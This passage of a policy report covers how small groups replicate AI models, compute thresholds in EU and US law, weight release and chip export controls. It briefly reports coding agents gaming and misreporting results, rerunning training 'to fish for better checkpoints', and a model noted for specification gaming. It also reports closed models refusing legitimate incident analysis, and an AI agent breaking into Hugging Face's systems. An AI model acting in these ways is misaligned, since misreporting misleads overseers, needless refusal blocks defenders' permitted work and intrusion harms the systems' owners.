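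For a group that wants to copy a model, the follow-up tests matter more, because copying starts from a published idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score in the study by rebuilding part of the method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 could not match the published score even when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas, not just coming up with them, is still a bottleneck.

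The agents also misreported their results. Both original models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An experienced engineer would catch this by checking the runs, but a group that uses agents because it has no experienced engineers might not, and could wrongly believe its copy was good, as Leahy did in 2019.

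Agents have done better at engineering in other tests. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. They had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Small groups replicating existing models need engineering more than original research, so the agents' failure at research may matter less to them.

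Agents do well when they can start from working code and a clear score. The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that AI systems helped set four recent records in the NanoGPT speedrun. It also describes AI-written chip code for part of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, that beat the best human versions by more than 15%. In a similar contest to train a small image-recognition model, most of the gains from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came from shortening the training schedule, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable started from a stronger program and improved it with ideas of its own.

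All of these experiments were small. None required an agent to keep hundreds of chips running for two months, as Meta's engineers struggled to do with OPT-175B. A useful next test would give agents the GPT-3 paper, a rented cluster and no existing training code, and measure how much human help they needed to reach a fixed score. Until someone does that, a forecaster has reason to expect agents to save time for a small team, but not to replace the team.

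### What could make diffusion slower?

Secrecy could slow small groups more than the GPT-3 cases suggest. Cottier estimates that publishing GPT-3's settings saved groups replicating it about 8% of the compute, which the formula converts to a delay of only about a month. Keeping secret a method that cuts the necessary compute to a third would delay them by 15 months. In the extreme case, outsiders would learn nothing new about data, software or methods and would benefit only from cheaper chips. The hardware gains between GPT-2 and its 2026 copies imply that training costs would then halve about every 31 months. At that rate, a group with $500,000 would have to wait 12 years before it could afford to train GPT-3.

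That case is unrealistic, because universities and Chinese companies still publish a great deal. But the 9.5-month halving time depends on them continuing to publish.

Rising budgets at the frontier are a more certain obstacle. If spending on the largest training run triples each year, it doubles about every 7.6 months. At that rate, a group with a fixed budget must wait 1.25 months longer to replicate a model for each month later that the model is released. To keep the wait constant, the group would have to triple its spending every year too.

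Epoch AI expects the number of notable models near the frontier to grow slowly. In its middle scenario, that number grows by 11% a year, while the total number of notable models grows by 18%. The largest run of 2030 in this scenario uses a $200 billion cluster, and 11 notable models that year use more than a tenth of that run's compute. There are three such models in the pessimistic scenario and 56 in the optimistic one.

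Reinforcement learning adds a cost that these forecasts mostly miss. The halving times come from pretraining, and Epoch AI's projections count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 was built from V3. Neither measures how quickly small groups are learning to do the expensive training that turned V3 into R1. Hugging Face's volunteers had copied R1's outputs within months but, a year later, had still not listed the reinforcement learning as complete. If developers keep moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and keep their practice problems and grading software private, forecasts based on old price trends will underestimate how hard it is to copy their models.

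With distillation, a group that can download a strong base model and buy a better model's answers doesn't have to wait until it can afford pretraining. The formula therefore applies to groups that want to train the whole model themselves, and it gives far too late a date for those that only want to use the ability.

The difference is largest for recent models. At the price Ai2 paid per operation for Olmo 3, the compute behind Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would cost about $1 billion. The formula implies that a non-profit with $3 million to spend on one run could train an equally good model in early 2032. The date would be January 2029 with a five-month halving time, or late 2033 with a 12-month one. Much of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, so even that range is probably too narrow. Someone willing to download an equally good model from a company would have had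 to wait only months.

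## What do the replications imply for rules based on computing power?

The university and volunteer projects described so far all used too little compute to trigger the strictest duties in European or American law. Rules based on training compute therefore apply mainly to rich companies, as their designers intended. But these rules are much less reliable for tracking an ability once somebody has shown it is possible, because later developers can often reach it with a fraction of the original compute.

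### Why regulators count operations

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, and doing so afterwards is difficult. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best substitute to use in a first check. A developer can calculate it in advance from the planned model size and amount of training text, and a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or the data. Using less compute to stay under a limit also tends to make the model worse, whereas a developer could lower a model's score on one benchmark and keep nearly all of its ability.

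Compute is also expensive, so few developers can buy much of it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶. Those figures are probably too low. They are based on a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, and to match them at that price, each chip would have to run at about 72% of its maximum speed in ordinary 16-bit training. Karpathy's small runs reached 50%. At the price Ai2 paid per operation for Olmo 3, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $21 million.

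More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Because none of these links is dependable, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use a compute threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, then choose most safeguards by testing what those models can do.

Even counting the operations used to train a model can be difficult. Two sensible methods gave totals for GPT-NeoX-20B that differed by more than 60%. Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters, since the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That argument is reasonable for a model far above a threshold, but the choice of method can determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

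### The thresholds and the models that cross them

The European Union uses two thresholds for training compute. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, is a sign that a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this corresponds to a typical model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, although by the 6ND formula such a model would have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission had first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

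The higher threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the law in force (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model above this level is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

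California and New York have set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more compute than that and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December. A federal reporting rule used the same threshold, but President Trump rescinded that rule in January 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A federal rule on chip exports also used 10²⁶, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

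The table compares some of the models discussed so far with these thresholds. GPT-3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4 are company models, included for comparison.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.009% | none |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | 0.6% | none |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3% | 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4% | 10²³ |
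| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% | 10²³ |
| Apertus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10²³ |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000% | all three |

When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower European threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* The originally proposed threshold of 10²² would also have covered GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's later Comma models and Ai2's largest Olmicro model.

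For a grassroots project, crossing 10²³ FLOP doesn't add much work. Developers who release a model under a free license and don't make money from it can skip the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. EleutherAI could easily have written such a summary for GPT-NeoX-20B, because it trained the model on the Pile, a dataset it had published itself. The copyright policy would have been harder, because the Pile included copyrighted books.

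Apertus, the largest public project, comes much closer to the serious duties. If the Swiss universities used 1.6 times as much compute for their next model, they would cross 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the exemptions for open-source models end. Heim and Koessler hoped that a well-chosen threshold would spare academic researchers, and so far this one has.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer still. Epoch AI estimates that it is 3% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. European regulators also count compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the legal total could easily be above 10²⁵. California's threshold is about ten times the estimate.

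### Old abilities spread while the leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why regulators might still want to concentrate on the biggest spenders. They adapted their argument from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which had applied it to training data. They write a model's performance as:

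performance = f_a( f_h(i) )

Here i is the money a developer spends on training. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods.

An improvement in either function has two effects. The *access effect* is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they can keep reaching new abilities first while older ones spread.

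A compute threshold applies to f_h(i), the middle quantity in the formula. Cheaper chips therefore bring more developers above the threshold, and better methods let developers below it build more capable models.

Matching GPT-2 became about a thousand times cheaper in seven years, but the largest publicly supported training runs fell further behind the leading models in compute.

The simplest form of the model does not predict a widening gap in compute. It assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits from the same improvements, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions, none of which has held in practice. Frontier spending has roughly tripled each year, OpenAI published GPT-2's design but almost nothing about GPT-4's, and hardly anyone who now uses a model as good as GPT-3 trained it.

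The formula also leaves out interest and skill. Google probably had the money to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020 but not the interest, and Apertus scored far below Olmo 3 despite using more compute in training.

Small developers can catch up if extra performance stops being useful, a point Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. GPT-2 may have been close to this ceiling for writing believable fake news, since people in the Cornell surveys found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from a version half its size.

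Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in models from the companies that spend the most, so overseeing those companies gives everyone else some time to prepare. They acknowledge an exception for specialized models. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a ninth of GPT-2's total. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and no threshold in the table would cover them.

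### Do fixed thresholds lose their meaning?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her main arguments is that small models keep outperforming large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B.

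These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice BLOOM's total. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon with less than a twentieth of the parameters, but it still took about a fifth of the compute to train.

Newer models are stronger evidence for Hooker's argument. Olmo 3.1 matched GPT-4's score on MMLU with about an eighteenth of the pretraining compute. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind the best closed models, or about level with the frontier in the second half of 2025. Grok 4, released that July, took about 50 times as much compute as V4 Pro. Both compute figures are estimates, and DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of stronger models, but the comparison still suggests that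 the compute needed for an ability can fall from well above California's threshold to below Europe's in less than a year.

The same thing should eventually happen with small groups. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a non-profit with $3 million for one run could first afford to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in late 2031. By the forecasting formula in the previous section, only a few months later it could train a model as good as Grok 4 with compute barely above the threshold, though Grok 4 itself took 50 times the threshold.

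Heim and Koessler reply that this happens gradually and that regulators can update their thresholds. European law requires the Commission to update them when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

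Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on which models they want to oversee. The people who wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice expected it to apply to about five to 15 companies, according to the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators who want to oversee only the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold, while those who want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it, because achieving that ability takes less compute each year.

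The difference between these aims soon becomes very large. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and uses two estimates of algorithmic progress from earlier in the report, along with Heim and Koessler's growth rate for the largest training runs.

| Aim | Change each year | Threshold in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a fixed ability, slower progress | divide by 1.6 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Catch a fixed ability, faster progress | divide by 2.8 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
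| Catch only the largest runs | multiply by 4 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

The lowest threshold would classify Apertus, Olmo 3 and Covenant-72B as posing systemic risk, while the highest would exclude even Grok 4. No single threshold can keep up with falling training costs without imposing the strictest duties on the universities and volunteers that regulators meant to leave alone.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable and would probably exempt grassroots projects. But it would also exempt last year's most dangerous model as soon as enough bigger ones came out, and developers couldn't know before training whether their model would end up above the threshold.

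### Abilities that training compute misses

A developer can also make a model more capable without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, extra computation when the model answers a question, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

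The EU has responded in part by counting more of the compute behind a model. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines require a distilled model's total to take into account the compute used to train the original, if the original was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. This stops a company from training a huge model, distilling it and claiming that the small version used too little compute to be regulated.

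That rule would be hard to apply to most of the grassroots copies. The Stanford students who built Alpaca could not look up how much compute OpenAI had used for text-davinci-003. They also started from an existing LLaMA model, and the Commission normally treats people who modify a model as its provider only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. Training Alpaca took about 0.03% as many chip-hours as pretraining LLaMA, so under current rules the students would probably have had no duties as providers.

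Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used for pretraining. They say later training usually adds only around 1% to the total, and that people fine-tune the same model too many times for anyone to keep measuring it. That advice made more sense before reasoning models. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so a count that ignored it would miss a large part of the compute used to train models such as Grok 4.

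Computation at run time is harder to regulate because the user decides how much to use. Making hundreds of attempts at one problem helps a hacker who can automatically check whether an attack worked, though the cost rises with every attempt and the same method improves the strongest models too. Evaluators can allow for this by giving a model many attempts in tests. But if regulators test only models above the compute threshold, they will not find out what smaller models can do. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities, so testing smaller models could close this gap.

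### Training over many sites

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI's o1 came out, argued that networked training could make thresholds harder to use. Spreading a training run over many sites makes the total number of operations harder to check, because no single cloud company supplies all the chips. It doesn't reduce that total, so it doesn't bring a model below a threshold.

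Distributed training networks are still too slow to matter much for rules based on computing power. Even with its full 20 participants, Covenant AI's network would need about four years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do it in 48 days, if its computers could train a model as efficiently as Folding@home's simulated proteins.

Regulators would also have somebody to contact, because startups organized the largest networked runs. The Commission's guidelines include examples of how to identify the responsible provider in a collaborative project. A network with no organizer and no central service would be much harder to regulate, but nobody has yet trained a large model that way.

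### After the weights are public

A threshold can affect what a developer does before releasing a model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. After a single release, limits on training therefore no longer matter for anyone who wants that model's abilities.

A developer may not have to comply with rules based on computing power until years after it publishes a model's weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold, and published the weights in July 2024. Because the model was on the market before August 2, 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, three years after people could first copy the model.

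The best reply is that regulators should act before the release, while the developer can still change its plans. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the GPT-4 period, argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If so, testing those models gives regulators some warning about what open-weight models will be able to do later. In 2026 that warning has come about three to ten months ahead.

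The rules also apply to foreign developers who make a model available for download in the EU, so in theory the Commission could require DeepSeek or Moonshot to test a model before publishing it. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it or restrict the official download, but people could still share copies elsewhere.

### Whom does withholding delay?

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model might keep the weights private. This gives defenders more time only if it delays attackers. Commey models both groups as searching for a substitute, such as a rival's model or stolen weights. Attackers find one at an average rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at λ_D. The chance of success in any week stays the same however long the search has lasted.

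The model gives early access more value than late access, using a discount rate ρ. The expected access of each group while the developer withholds the model, in discounted years, is:

A = λ / ( ρ(λ + ρ) )

This rises with λ, so withholding gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. Commey's example uses λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35, which makes access a year from now worth about 70% as much as access today. For attackers:

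A = 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09

| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Chance of finding one within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted years of access if the model is withheld | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years of access if it is released at once | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Loss from withholding | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Withholding the model hurts the defenders more than the attackers, though the defenders would still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

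The company may still have reason not to publish the weights. Some people would misuse a free model but wouldn't bother to find a substitute, so release would give them nearly all of the ability. Under Commey's full set of assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. The exact delay means little because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. A head start works only if defenders use it. At the example's rates, a one-year head start gives them a 70% chance of putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast, that chance can drop to 11%.

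Commey chose all these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Other plausible rates reverse the result. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected access at the end of the first year as to the defenders'.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but the history of open-weight models suggests that many of them would get the same one on the same day, when a company publishes its weights. If everyone could use such a model immediately, the two rates would be nearly equal and the attackers' advantage would almost disappear. The remaining advantage would depend on who could run the model. A government hacking team is more likely than a small hospital to have the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs.

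Restrictions did hinder defenders after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but they refused requests that contained real attack code. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own machines. The investigation covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey notes that nobody compared the models under matched conditions, so this one case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much they delay the work.

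### Did chip export controls slow Chinese developers?

Export controls limit who can buy the chips used to train models, regardless of the size of the training run. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. It relaxed the rules somewhat in January 2026, when it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. In May it confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world.

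There is some evidence that the export controls held Chinese companies back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with the rules. DeepSeek used about a fiftieth as much computing power to train V4 Pro as xAI used to train Grok 4. A shortage of chips had probably limited EleutherAI in the same way.

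The evidence that the controls delayed capability for long is much weaker. While they were in force, Chinese companies built most of the open-weight models that have stayed within months of the frontier. On AISI's hacking tests, the lag of open models shrank between 2025 and July 2026. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model almost twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's best, though Amazon faces no such limits. That is only one comparison, but it suggests that access to chips was not the main difference between the two companies.

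None of these facts shows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls. They might have matched the frontier, or been just as far behind with larger, less efficient models. DeepSeek's smaller training runs could be due to a smaller budget as well as a shortage of chips, and distillation may have made up for some of the missing compute. The relaxed rules for the H200 offer a partial test. If Chinese companies bought many of these chips and their lag then shrank faster than before, that would suggest the controls had been slowing them down. However, Commey points out that while chip controls may delay the next model, they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.
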